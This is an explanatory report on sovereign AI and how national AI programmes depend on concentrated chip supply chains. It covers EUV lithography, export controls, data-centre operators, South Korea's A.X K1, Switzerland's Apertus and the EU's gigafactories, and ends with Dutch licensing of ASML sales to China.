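# Sovereign AI, Dependence on Chip Suppliers and the Prospects for Common Safety Rules

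## What sovereign AI, the chip supply chain and interoperability mean

Sovereign AI is a state's ability to build, run or govern artificial intelligence on its own terms. The phrase came into use around 2020, mostly in European arguments about data protection and control over digital infrastructure. According to *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025), it spread after November 2023, when Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, used it on an earnings call. Huang had a commercial interest in the idea, because a government that builds its own AI needs processors and will probably buy them from Nvidia.

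A government that pays for a data centre, trains a model in its own language and writes its own AI law can still depend on a few foreign companies, and the states that regulate them, for its hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, showing that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power ("compute") behind frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Almost every other state uses those models through foreign cloud services and programming interfaces.

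This dependence affects safety rules as well as industrial policy. Several jurisdictions now regulate developers of frontier models, and one model may be subject to all their rules. Each regulator could accept the others' safety work or insist on its own. A country that supplies chips can attach safety conditions to them, but a country that fears losing its supply may be less willing to trust the supplier's tests. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

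### Definitions of sovereign AI

Under the strictest definition, which Dale calls "full-stack" sovereignty, a country needs its own data, models, chips and data centres, and the supply chain behind each. Only China arguably qualifies, in Dale's view, because Chinese firms work at every step. Dale grants the United States de facto sovereignty because Washington can influence the foreign companies on which it relies. But a country can meet the strict definition and still lag behind, because its firms may be weak at some steps. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it cannot sell them to China.

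Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that full-stack sovereignty is infeasible for almost every country. They treat sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI, and they recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies and spreads them over more suppliers. The Brookings Institution, which published the report, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, all of which would lose out if countries generally turned to self-sufficiency. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also finds full sovereignty out of reach for most nations, and the supply-chain figures below support the same conclusion.

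*AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), separates "harder" notions of sovereignty, which require domestic components throughout, from "softer" ones, which require some strategic control over foreign components. The softer kind is affordable but may give a false sense of security, because the vendor keeps its leverage. The paper adopts a definition between the two, in which sovereignty is the capacity to choose one's dependencies and rearrange them when necessary. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, makes this more practical by proposing that public institutions should be able to audit the systems they use, keep essential services going during a disruption, and change suppliers. A health ministry may have full legal authority over a diagnostic system and still fail this test if nobody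 in the country can check how the system works.

The American government defines sovereign AI in a way that suits an exporter. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told governments that they could have sovereign AI by adopting American technology, with infrastructure, data, models and policies "within your borders, under your control", according to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* in the newsletter consensusdrift. Location and ownership give a buyer only part of that control, because it still needs replacement chips and software updates. *Sovereign AI* (Wright, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers examined the "sovereign" products of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI and found that these often rearrange dependence on the vendor rather than end it.

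Much of the disagreement about sovereign AI disappears once a speaker specifies whether they mean compute, data or models. Stanford HAI lists three possible tests for compute: the territory where the data centre stands, the nationality of the firm that owns it, and the nationality of the chip supplier. A data centre in Malaysia that belongs to Amazon and runs on Nvidia chips passes only the first test. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) points out that Malaysia hosts both Amazon and Alibaba, which preserves an exit option but exposes the sites to American and Chinese law. A law that requires data to be stored inside the country (data localisation) does not stop a foreign company from managing the data it stores there. A government can download and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has published, without the developer's permission, but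 it still needs chips to run it.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, turn the trade-off into a planning problem. They score a country between 0 and 1 on data (D), compute (C), models (M) and norms (N, the fit of AI systems with local languages and values), and add up the scores with weights that the government chooses: S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N. Spending on each brings diminishing returns, and the score for models includes a bonus proportional to D × C, which vanishes if the country has neglected either one. The government also picks a degree of openness O, from 0 (autarky) to 1, so as to maximise

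W = αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

Here α is the weight on sovereignty, the logarithm represents the benefits of foreign collaboration (g and k set their size), and the last term is the harm from exposure to foreign pressure. Setting the derivative with respect to O to zero gives O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k, restricted to between 0 and 1. A government should therefore open up until the added harm from exposure equals the added benefit. The model's weak point is its assumption that exposure rises linearly with overall openness. A cut-off is abrupt, and the damage depends on which input is lost.

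### How companies make an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia dominates design, the first step in producing these chips, partly because programmers have spent years writing code for its software tools. Moving to another chip can mean rewriting that code and retraining engineers. Huawei is the leading designer in China.

Chip designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out billions of transistors and check the circuit before manufacturing. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and the German-owned Siemens EDA lead this market. The finished design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. Lithography machines there use light to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, and other machines deposit and etch material between exposures. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV)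 light, and ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips, while Huawei relies on SMIC, a Chinese foundry that works without EUV.

AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that it spends less time waiting for data. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron supply all of this memory. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit, and TSMC does most of this work too. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the packaged chips on boards and build them into servers with networking and cooling. The servers then go into data centres, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest cloud operators.

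Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts most of these steps on one scale. The table gives the main figures for the 2025 market, based on data as of July 2026.

| Step | Leading firms | Leading share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia | 86% | not available |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
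| Leading-edge fabrication | mainly TSMC | 92% (Taiwan) | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |

The index is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust authorities use. It is 10,000 times the sum of the squared market shares, so a firm with 90% of a market contributes 10,000 × 0.9² = 8,100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about seven for cloud services, a little over two for memory and barely more than one for packaging. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The figures differ in quality. The share for chip design is an analysts' estimate. The 92% for Taiwan comes from a 2021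 study, so it is better read as "nearly all" than as a current measurement.

Steps with this few suppliers are chokepoints because whoever controls them can deny others the product. A chokepoint's strength depends partly on market share. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds the cost of switching, the time a buyer needs to approve a new supplier, existing stocks and the years needed to build new capacity. Server assembly and EUV lithography are both necessary, but a buyer can find another assembler far sooner than anyone can build a rival to ASML in EUV lithography.

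The price of a minor input matters less than access to it. Akimitsu notes that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. Suppose the gallium in a chip makes up a thousandth of its cost. Doubling the gallium price would then add about 0.1%, which buyers would hardly notice, but a manufacturer with no gallium could not make the chip. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. So China, the target of most chip controls, has a chokepoint of its own further up the supply chain, and the United States, despite its strength in design and software, depends on Asian factories and Chinese metals.

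### Export licences and the foreign direct product rule

A government uses a chokepoint mainly through export controls, which are rules that require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to a foreign destination or person. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. An exporter has to determine the item's classification number, destination, recipient and intended use. AI chips fall under number 3A090 if they exceed a performance threshold. BIS measures this by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800 in the October 2023 rules.

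An exporter applies for a licence if the combination of item, destination and recipient requires one and no exception applies. BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and can approve it, refuse it or approve it with conditions, such as reports on where the chips are or a ban on passing them on. The regulations also set the starting point for the review, such as a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. Washington can therefore open or close a market by changing that starting point, without changing the list of controlled chips.

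Many of these chips never enter the United States. A foundry in Taiwan can make a chip for a Chinese customer and ship it directly to China. The foreign direct product rule brings such a sale under American law if the chip meets two conditions. First, it must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Second, it must be bound for a destination or customer that the rule names. Every leading foundry uses American tools, so nearly every advanced chip meets the first condition. The United States applied the rule to Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced chips for China in October 2022. A foundry that ignored the rule would risk penalties and the loss of American equipment.

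Chips are harder to control after they are sold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chip controls depend on someone being able to verify who uses the chips and for what, detect resale through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent compute in the cloud. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

### Weaponised interdependence

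The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that states can use global networks to coerce others, whereas economists long expected trade to make coercion unattractive because each side would hurt itself by breaking it off. In their account, these networks tend to grow around a few hubs that become very hard to avoid, because new users connect where most others already are and the largest provider gains from scale. Companies build the networks for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can collect information that passes through the hub, which is called the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's prison in which one guard can watch every inmate. It can also shut others out of the hub, which is called the chokepoint effect.

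A state can exploit a hub on its territory only if it has laws and agencies that can compel the hub to obey. Farrell and Newman support this with two cases. In the SWIFT network, which carries payment messages between banks, the United States and its allies could read the traffic and also expel a country's banks. On the internet, the United States gathered enormous amounts of data but had no institutions that could order its companies to cut other states off. The European Union had some authority over SWIFT, but its financial regulation was too fragmented for it to use that authority independently.

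Both histories concern communications, and a supply chain for physical goods works somewhat differently. The chokepoint effect carries over well because the hubs exist, and BIS and the foreign direct product rule are the kind of institution the theory requires. The panopticon effect is weaker because a chip does not send information back to its maker after the sale. The nearest equivalents are licence applications and customer records, which show who is buying how much compute, and cloud services, whose operators know who rents their machines.

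The theory also predicts that coercion encourages exit. States stay in a network only while they gain more than they lose by it, so each use of a chokepoint gives its targets, and states that fear being next, a reason to build alternatives. Farrell and Newman already had an example from chips, where Washington's move to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from global supply chains appears to have prompted a major rethink in Beijing about foreign chipmakers. They thought allies leaving would be a greater danger to American power, because allies control important hubs or could credibly set up substitutes. The theory doesn't predict how quickly states will leave, which limits its use. If a replacement takes ten years to build, a threat can work for most of that decade, even while it speeds up the replacement.

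In EUV lithography, no rival hub has appeared and the imbalance has not shrunk, contrary to what scholars in the liberal tradition, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected. But more than one country now controls chokepoints. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, and he counts both Nvidia's share of AI chips and China's roughly 90% share of rare-earth refining. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 essay in the same magazine by the theory's two originators, likewise describes other powers as having their own chokepoints. Two states that can each cut the other off have reason both to bargain and to reduce their exposure.

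### Four grades of interoperability

Interoperability between national regimes is the degree to which one country can understand, use or accept safety work done under another's rules. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, the ITU, stresses that this does not require identical rules. Howell and Ifayemi's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* distinguishes aligning written requirements from aligning institutions, which lets authorities recognise each other's work. Examples from product safety show how far countries can take each kind of alignment.

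The loosest grade of interoperability is shared terms and tests. For example, the label "IP67" on a phone means that, under an international standard, it keeps out dust and survives half an hour in a metre of water. The label means the same thing across countries, but it does not require any regulator to allow the phone to be sold.

At the next grade, several regulators accept evidence in the same format. A pharmaceutical company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States, the European Union and Japan can use the Common Technical Document, with a regional section for each. This saves the company a great deal of work, but each regulator still reviews the evidence itself, and one may approve a drug that another rejects.

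With mutual recognition, authorities go further and accept each other's tests, audits or approvals as sufficient. Under an agreement between the United States and the European Union, the American drug regulator can rely on an Irish inspection of a factory in Ireland instead of sending its own team. The two sides did not have to merge their laws, but they spent years assessing each other's inspectorates, because an authority that waives its own check has to trust the competence and independence of whoever does it.

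Common rules are the closest form of interoperability. A toy that meets the European Union's safety law can be sold in every member state because the same requirements apply in all of them. Common rules require a shared legislature or a binding treaty, and negotiators may be able to agree only on what the least demanding party will accept. Howell and Ifayemi warn against such a lowest common denominator even in work on documentation, where much less is at stake than in a common law.

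## National AI programmes and what they still depend on

By mid-2026 about one country in three had a government-backed project to build its own AI data centres, models or data sets. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which counts these projects, gives four motives for them in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*: security, the economy, culture and autonomy, which often overlap.

### Why governments want their own AI

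Security is one motive for sovereign AI. Ukraine started a defence data platform in the first half of 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). A country at war has good reason to keep control of its military data and the tools that analyse it.

The economic motive for national AI programmes is to keep some of the profits, skilled jobs and productivity gains at home. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the United Kingdom's Sovereign AI Unit began a £500 million investment phase in April 2026 to back British firms.

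India illustrates the cultural motive, because global developers have little commercial reason to serve many of its languages. The government supports Sarvam, whose models are trained on Indian-language text and are already used in health and education. CNAS counts 11 sovereign AI projects in India, more than in any other country in its index. Four are infrastructure programmes that India added in the first half of 2026, including one of its largest computing clusters. India is also one of the few countries with working programmes for all three of compute, models and data. But it still needs foreign chips and some foreign capital. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is financing an Indian supercomputer that uses American chips.

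An official French document lists the Adastra supercomputer among three machines that strengthen the country's "strategic autonomy". The part of Adastra that France added for AI in 2024 contains 112 processors from AMD in a system from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and both companies are American.

Success means different things under these motives. India can serve Tamil speakers well with a model that falls short of the frontier and runs on American chips. A government that wants protection against a foreign cut-off faces a much harder test, because it has to consider what would happen to its chips, software and models in a dispute.

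### What the CNAS index counts

CNAS includes a project in its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) if it passes three tests. The government must give material support through both a formal instrument, such as a law or contract, and a contribution, such as money, land or computing time. The project must explicitly treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset. The public contribution must reach $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or data set. If a government publishes no budget, CNAS judges the scale from other signs, such as the hardware or the size of the model.

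CNAS counts only projects that date from December 2022 or later, just after the release of ChatGPT, and data centres must be in the country or its region. It does not count ordinary government subscriptions to commercial AI services. It excludes the United States and China to track what happens beyond the two leaders, although it may add them later. Its percentages therefore describe only countries trying to catch up with the leaders or depend less on them.

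The August 2026 update covers 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023. Infrastructure accounts for 59% of projects, models for 32% and data for 9%. Governments added 41 projects in the first half of 2026, and 80% of these involved infrastructure. Of the 67 countries, 40% have only one project.

Investment is far more concentrated than activity. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. The investment figures are the least reliable in the index. As CNAS acknowledges, they add together announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents often don't distinguish them. For example, the index lists a $3.54 billion budget for a government cloud in Abu Dhabi with "more than 4,000" Nvidia chips. If the number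 is close to 4,000, that comes to nearly $900,000 a chip, so the budget presumably covers a much wider programme. The totals show where governments have made large promises, but they are a poor guide to how much compute each country has.

Nvidia is listed as the chip supplier for 45% of the infrastructure projects, but the true share is probably higher because some entries do not identify the chips. More than three-fifths of projects have at least one disclosed foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involve an American company.

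The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026. This rise may not mean that countries are becoming more independent, because a project with no disclosed foreign partner can still depend completely on a foreign chip supplier. For example, the entry for South Korea's A.X K1 model lists only Korean partners, but the developers trained the model on Nvidia chips, according to its technical description.

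Most governments that want a national model fine-tune an open-weight model, training it further on local data. Of the 25 projects that name their starting point, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. About three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Thailand. The number of models that countries train from scratch has roughly doubled every year, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign providers. According to CNAS, models trained from scratch make up about 40% of model projects, and all of them lag far behind the most advanced models.

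### Who operates the world's data centres

A data centre can be subject to the authority of a foreign government as well as its host, because states also claim authority over their own companies abroad. The Amazon and Alibaba sites in Malaysia are examples. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how common this is. They searched for projects in 193 countries by putting a standard question to an AI search tool, then checked the underlying news reports, government announcements and industry sources by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, worth a combined $360 billion. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

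Few of these projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers weighted each project by its investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American shares were 27% of the projects and 56% of the value. Projects operated by domestic companies made up 11% of the total value, and those operated by Chinese companies 5%.

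The largest gap in the data is that 36% of the value had no known operator. The American share would stay at 48% if none of those operators were American and rise to 84% if all of them were. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%. Investment is also an imperfect measure of compute, because construction and equipment costs vary between countries and large buyers get discounts. Public sources probably miss many Chinese facilities. The data also predate the largest Gulf projects and the European Union's current building plans, so the study is better evidence of a pattern than of today's exact shares.

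Richardson and colleagues go on to estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could claim authority over. They start from another estimate, that 54% of capacity stands on American soil, and add 48% of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The 76% figure has all the weaknesses of the 48% figure, and the researchers warn that it may be too high because Chinese data are scarce. A legal claim also does not guarantee control, which depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the host country resists. Still, operators could become a way to enforce safety rules abroad.

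Replacing an American operator with a domestic one removes only part of this exposure. Every AI project whose graphics processors the researchers could identify used American designs. The host country would escape the US government's authority over the operator, but would still need that government's permission, or at least its tolerance, to buy the next generation of chips.

### South Korea's A.X K1

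South Korea has gone further than most countries by paying companies to train large models from scratch. One result is A.X K1, a language model from a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom. The company's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) says the aim is to reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models and to build a model that understands Korean language and culture.

A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each piece of text through a few specialised parts of the network, so only 33 billion are active at a time. This lowers the cost of running the model, although the computer still has to hold all 519 billion in memory.

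The engineers worked out how much training they could afford from the hardware. They planned to use 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for 75 days and assumed that each would perform 384 trillion operations per second:

1,024 × (75 × 86,400 seconds) × 3.84 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

In practice, each chip initially managed only about 95 trillion operations per second, mainly because communication between machines was slow. Korean engineers reorganised the work and raised this to about 302 trillion. That was still below the plan, so SK Telecom expanded the cluster by 50%, to 1,536 American chips, and pre-training took about 73 days.

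South Korea gained control over the finished model. SK Telecom published the parameters under a licence that allows anyone to run, modify and sell the model. A Korean ministry can keep a copy on its own machines, and no foreign company or government can withdraw it. The country also gained engineers who have experience training at this scale, and Korean data that the developers collected and processed themselves.

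The gain in capability is less clear. SK Telecom compared A.X K1 with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6. A.X K1 scored 89.8 on a mathematics competition, ahead of their 88.4 and 86.0. But it led outright on only one of five tests of Korean knowledge and language, and on another, KoBALT, it scored 48.8 against their 59.7 and 59.2. SK Telecom attributes the wider shortfall to its smaller training budget. A Korean agency could therefore have got similar Korean-language performance from a free Chinese model. The case for A.X K1 has to rest mostly on knowing how the developers built it and being able to build another.

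Building a new model still requires American hardware. SK Telecom trained its successor model, A.X K2, on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, according to the company's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Nvidia also published the largest single source of the model's English web text. This dependence is milder because Nvidia cannot take back a data set that others have downloaded.

The South Korean government itself distributes American chips. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that it promised about 1,000 Nvidia B200s in the second half of 2026 to the three teams left in its national model competition. Two Korean chip designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, work with teams in the competition and might eventually offer an alternative. South Korea also has some leverage because Nvidia needs Korean high-bandwidth memory.

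The competition shows how quickly a national goal can go out of date. Its original target was about 95% of the performance of the leading global models. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the entrants scored between 31 and 47 on an index that combines several benchmarks. Motif 3 scored highest and ranked tenth in the world, but the government eliminated it because expert and user assessments carried 60 of the 100 points and it did less well on usability. That choice was defensible if the aim is wide use in industry and public services, but it fits poorly with the aim of matching the leading models.

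The government has since acknowledged that progress abroad, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos, has changed the competition. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government plans to spend 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) on a separate frontier programme from March 2027. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that both programmes can last, because companies and public bodies will prefer the more capable model. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to first say what the new programme should achieve and by when, since next year's frontier will differ from today's.

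### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. Its developers published the training data and code as well as the parameters, so outsiders can check what it was trained on, which they cannot do with most open-weight models.

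The canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout, although Apertus is generally well below the frontier. This is one task, and some of the advantage may come from the fine-tuning, which the canton could also have tried on Llama. But the example shows that a model can be good enough for a sensitive public service without being among the world's best.

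A canton that runs Apertus on its own computers does not have to send confidential text to a foreign company or depend on that company's licence. It can also ask Swiss researchers how the model works, which gives it an advantage over a canton that fine-tunes Llama. Switzerland still depends on American hardware, however. The developers trained Apertus on Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer that Hewlett Packard Enterprise built with Nvidia chips. If American suppliers stopped selling to Switzerland, it could keep using the model but would struggle to train a much larger one.

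### The European Union's gigafactories

The European Union has put computing capacity first. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. Each would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre running in the EU, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026). The plan is for around €10 billion of public money to attract €20 billion from private investors. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for starting operations.

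Public authorities will support the EU's AI gigafactories by promising to buy computing time once the sites are running. Private consortia have to raise the construction money themselves, but part of their income is safe. The EU's purchases can equal up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating states must at least match them. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that the EU has so far committed only €1 billion. A further €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

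At the maximum rate, €1 billion would support equipment worth about €5.9 billion. The Commission expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion, so the committed money would cover one site, or perhaps two. The EU could support more sites by contributing a smaller share to each, but investors would then carry more of the risk.

If the sites open, European authorities will be guaranteed a share of computing time at facilities in Europe. A European developer could train a large model without renting machines in the United States. The EU would also gain some control over who gets access in a shortage, at least for the capacity it has bought.

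The chips will still come from America, and operators will have to replace them as newer ones appear. The scale is also less impressive beside American projects. Seven sites with 100,000 chips each would have 700,000 in total, while a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has some 550,000, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. Industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in America, which makes every training run more expensive.

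Foreign cloud companies may also become important customers. Open Future, a think tank that favours public alternatives to commercial AI, points out that the tender lets global providers act as anchor customers, whose large contracts make a site viable. Those customers may keep control of the services they run there, and the site's sovereignty conditions may not apply to them. Bidders that rely on a few large customers must present a plan to diversify over time. Anchor customers reduce the risk of an expensive, empty data centre, but Europe could end up subsidising sites that mainly serve the companies it wants to depend on less.

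### Training a model or only running one

CNAS agrees with the Brookings and CSET researchers that full sovereignty is out of reach, and says this is true even of the United States. None of the three European and Korean programmes above comes close to full sovereignty. But many governments would settle for keeping hospitals, ministries and power companies working if a foreign supplier withdraws.

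This is where the distinction between training and inference is useful. Inference means running a trained model. A state has training sovereignty if it can produce competitive models itself, and inference sovereignty if it can run adequate models on infrastructure it controls. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that most countries should aim for the latter and keep a fallback model, stored locally, for when they lose access to a better one. It gives these rough costs:

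| What a state pays for | Indicative cost |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model for national languages | less than $10 million |
| Independent testing and skilled staff | tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Domestic inference for government and critical services | tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| One frontier training programme in late 2027 | $1–3 billion (projected) |
| Cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3–5 billion, plus 130–180 megawatts of power |
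| One-gigawatt AI data centre | nearly $40 billion |

SK Telecom used up to 1,536 chips to train A.X K1, but a single server with eight H200s could hold the finished model. At one byte per parameter, the model occupies 519 gigabytes, and each H200 has about 140 gigabytes of memory. An agency could start with one such server, but serving a whole government would take many.

The fallback also becomes easier for a country to afford over time, while frontier models become harder to afford. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which reduces it by a factor of about 23 over three years, before any improvement in hardware. The cost of the leading models has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, or roughly 43-fold over three years.

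Older AI models are good enough for much public work, such as translation, document search and routine code review. Even in cyber security, they can sort through logs and help decide which software to repair first. The United Kingdom has largely chosen this approach, with more public compute, a national model in development and a government institute that tests AI systems. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, whereas a frontier training cluster needs some 25 to 35 times as much.

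Open-weight models are the weakest fallback where an opponent may have a better model. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. A country that defends itself with the weaker model could be at a serious disadvantage against an attacker with the stronger one. However, the testers had switched off some safeguards on the American models, so ordinary customers would not have had the same attacking power.

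Large open models also need substantial hardware. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, the entire memory of ten H200s, and its developer, Moonshot AI, recommends at least 64 chips to serve it. Downloading the parameters gives a government no fallback if it has nowhere to run them, and running them on a foreign company's cloud still leaves it dependent on a foreign supplier. Because chips age, a stock of them might keep services going through a dispute of a year or two, but it would not support a permanent break with American suppliers.

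Political decisions could also cut off access to open-weight models. Washington has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese ones, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing more. Governments that already hold a copy of a model would be much safer than those that download or rent it when they need it. This risk is also a reason to train models such as Apertus and A.X K1, even though stronger foreign models are available for free. A country that has trained one model can train another if open models become unavailable, provided it still has chips.

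National training programmes take money and skilled people from other uses. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that a state with limited resources would gain more security today by fixing basic weaknesses in its critical systems than by training a model. South Korea risks paying for two overlapping programmes, and the EU risks building sites before it has enough European customers. A fallback that nobody uses in normal times may also fail in an emergency, because staff have not learned to work with it.

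Relying on foreign models carries risks that are harder to budget for. In June 2026, an American order led to the withdrawal of two leading models, and businesses had to stop work that depended on them. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to keep serving foreign customers, but a government order can override it. Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own Galileo system despite decades of alliance. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives to GPS, which they could already use for free.

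On balance, the reply to the sceptics is right about most everyday public services. Inference capacity and a tested fallback cost a small fraction of a frontier programme and would prevent the worst effects of a sudden cut-off. They would not match the best foreign models in cyber defence or advanced research, so governments that care about those fields will still have to bargain for access to those models.

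A country that runs its own model is also responsible for that model's safety. Fine-tuning can remove the original developer's safeguards, so a test of Llama in the United States may be a poor guide to the safety of a version that a health ministry has adapted. Egypt, Singapore and Thailand all have projects that build on Alibaba's Qwen models, so their regulators could share tests of the same base model and then check their own changes separately. Each would need people who can judge the others' tests. Independent testing is among the cheaper items in the table, but most government sovereign AI projects are for infrastructure.

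## Taiwan and the Netherlands: countries that control one step of chipmaking

A small state that cannot afford a complete AI industry could still gain influence by controlling one step of chipmaking that everyone needs. The Netherlands and Taiwan are the best tests of this idea, because ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and TSMC does nearly all of the most advanced fabrication. Both governments have more to bargain with than countries that only buy chips. Even so, the United States has pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales and Taiwan to build factories in America.

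### Why EUV machines have no substitute

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light. Engineers estimate it with the formula

d = k × λ / NA

Here d is half the distance between neighbouring lines, λ is the wavelength, NA measures the range of angles from which the optics can focus light, and k depends on the rest of the process. The best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of 1.35. Standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and have an NA of 0.33. If k is 0.3 for both, d is about 43 nanometres for DUV and 12 for EUV. A factory can print finer patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, as SMIC does, but each extra exposure takes time and adds errors.

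A laser produces EUV light by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* describes two German suppliers, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, as irreplaceable. A competitor would therefore have to reproduce several companies' work while ASML kept improving its machines. The most advanced EUV machines cost about $380 million each. ASML sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV machines in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

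The light source in ASML's machines comes from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013. ASML's monopoly therefore depends partly on American technology, which gives the US government a legal claim over the machines.

### Dutch licences for sales to China

After American lobbying, the Dutch government let a licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse in 2019. ASML has never delivered one there (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that one might be operating in China anyway. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

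Controls on DUV machines came later. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) announced a licence requirement for some of these machines and cited the military uses of advanced chips. The order applied to all destinations, although China was the obvious target.

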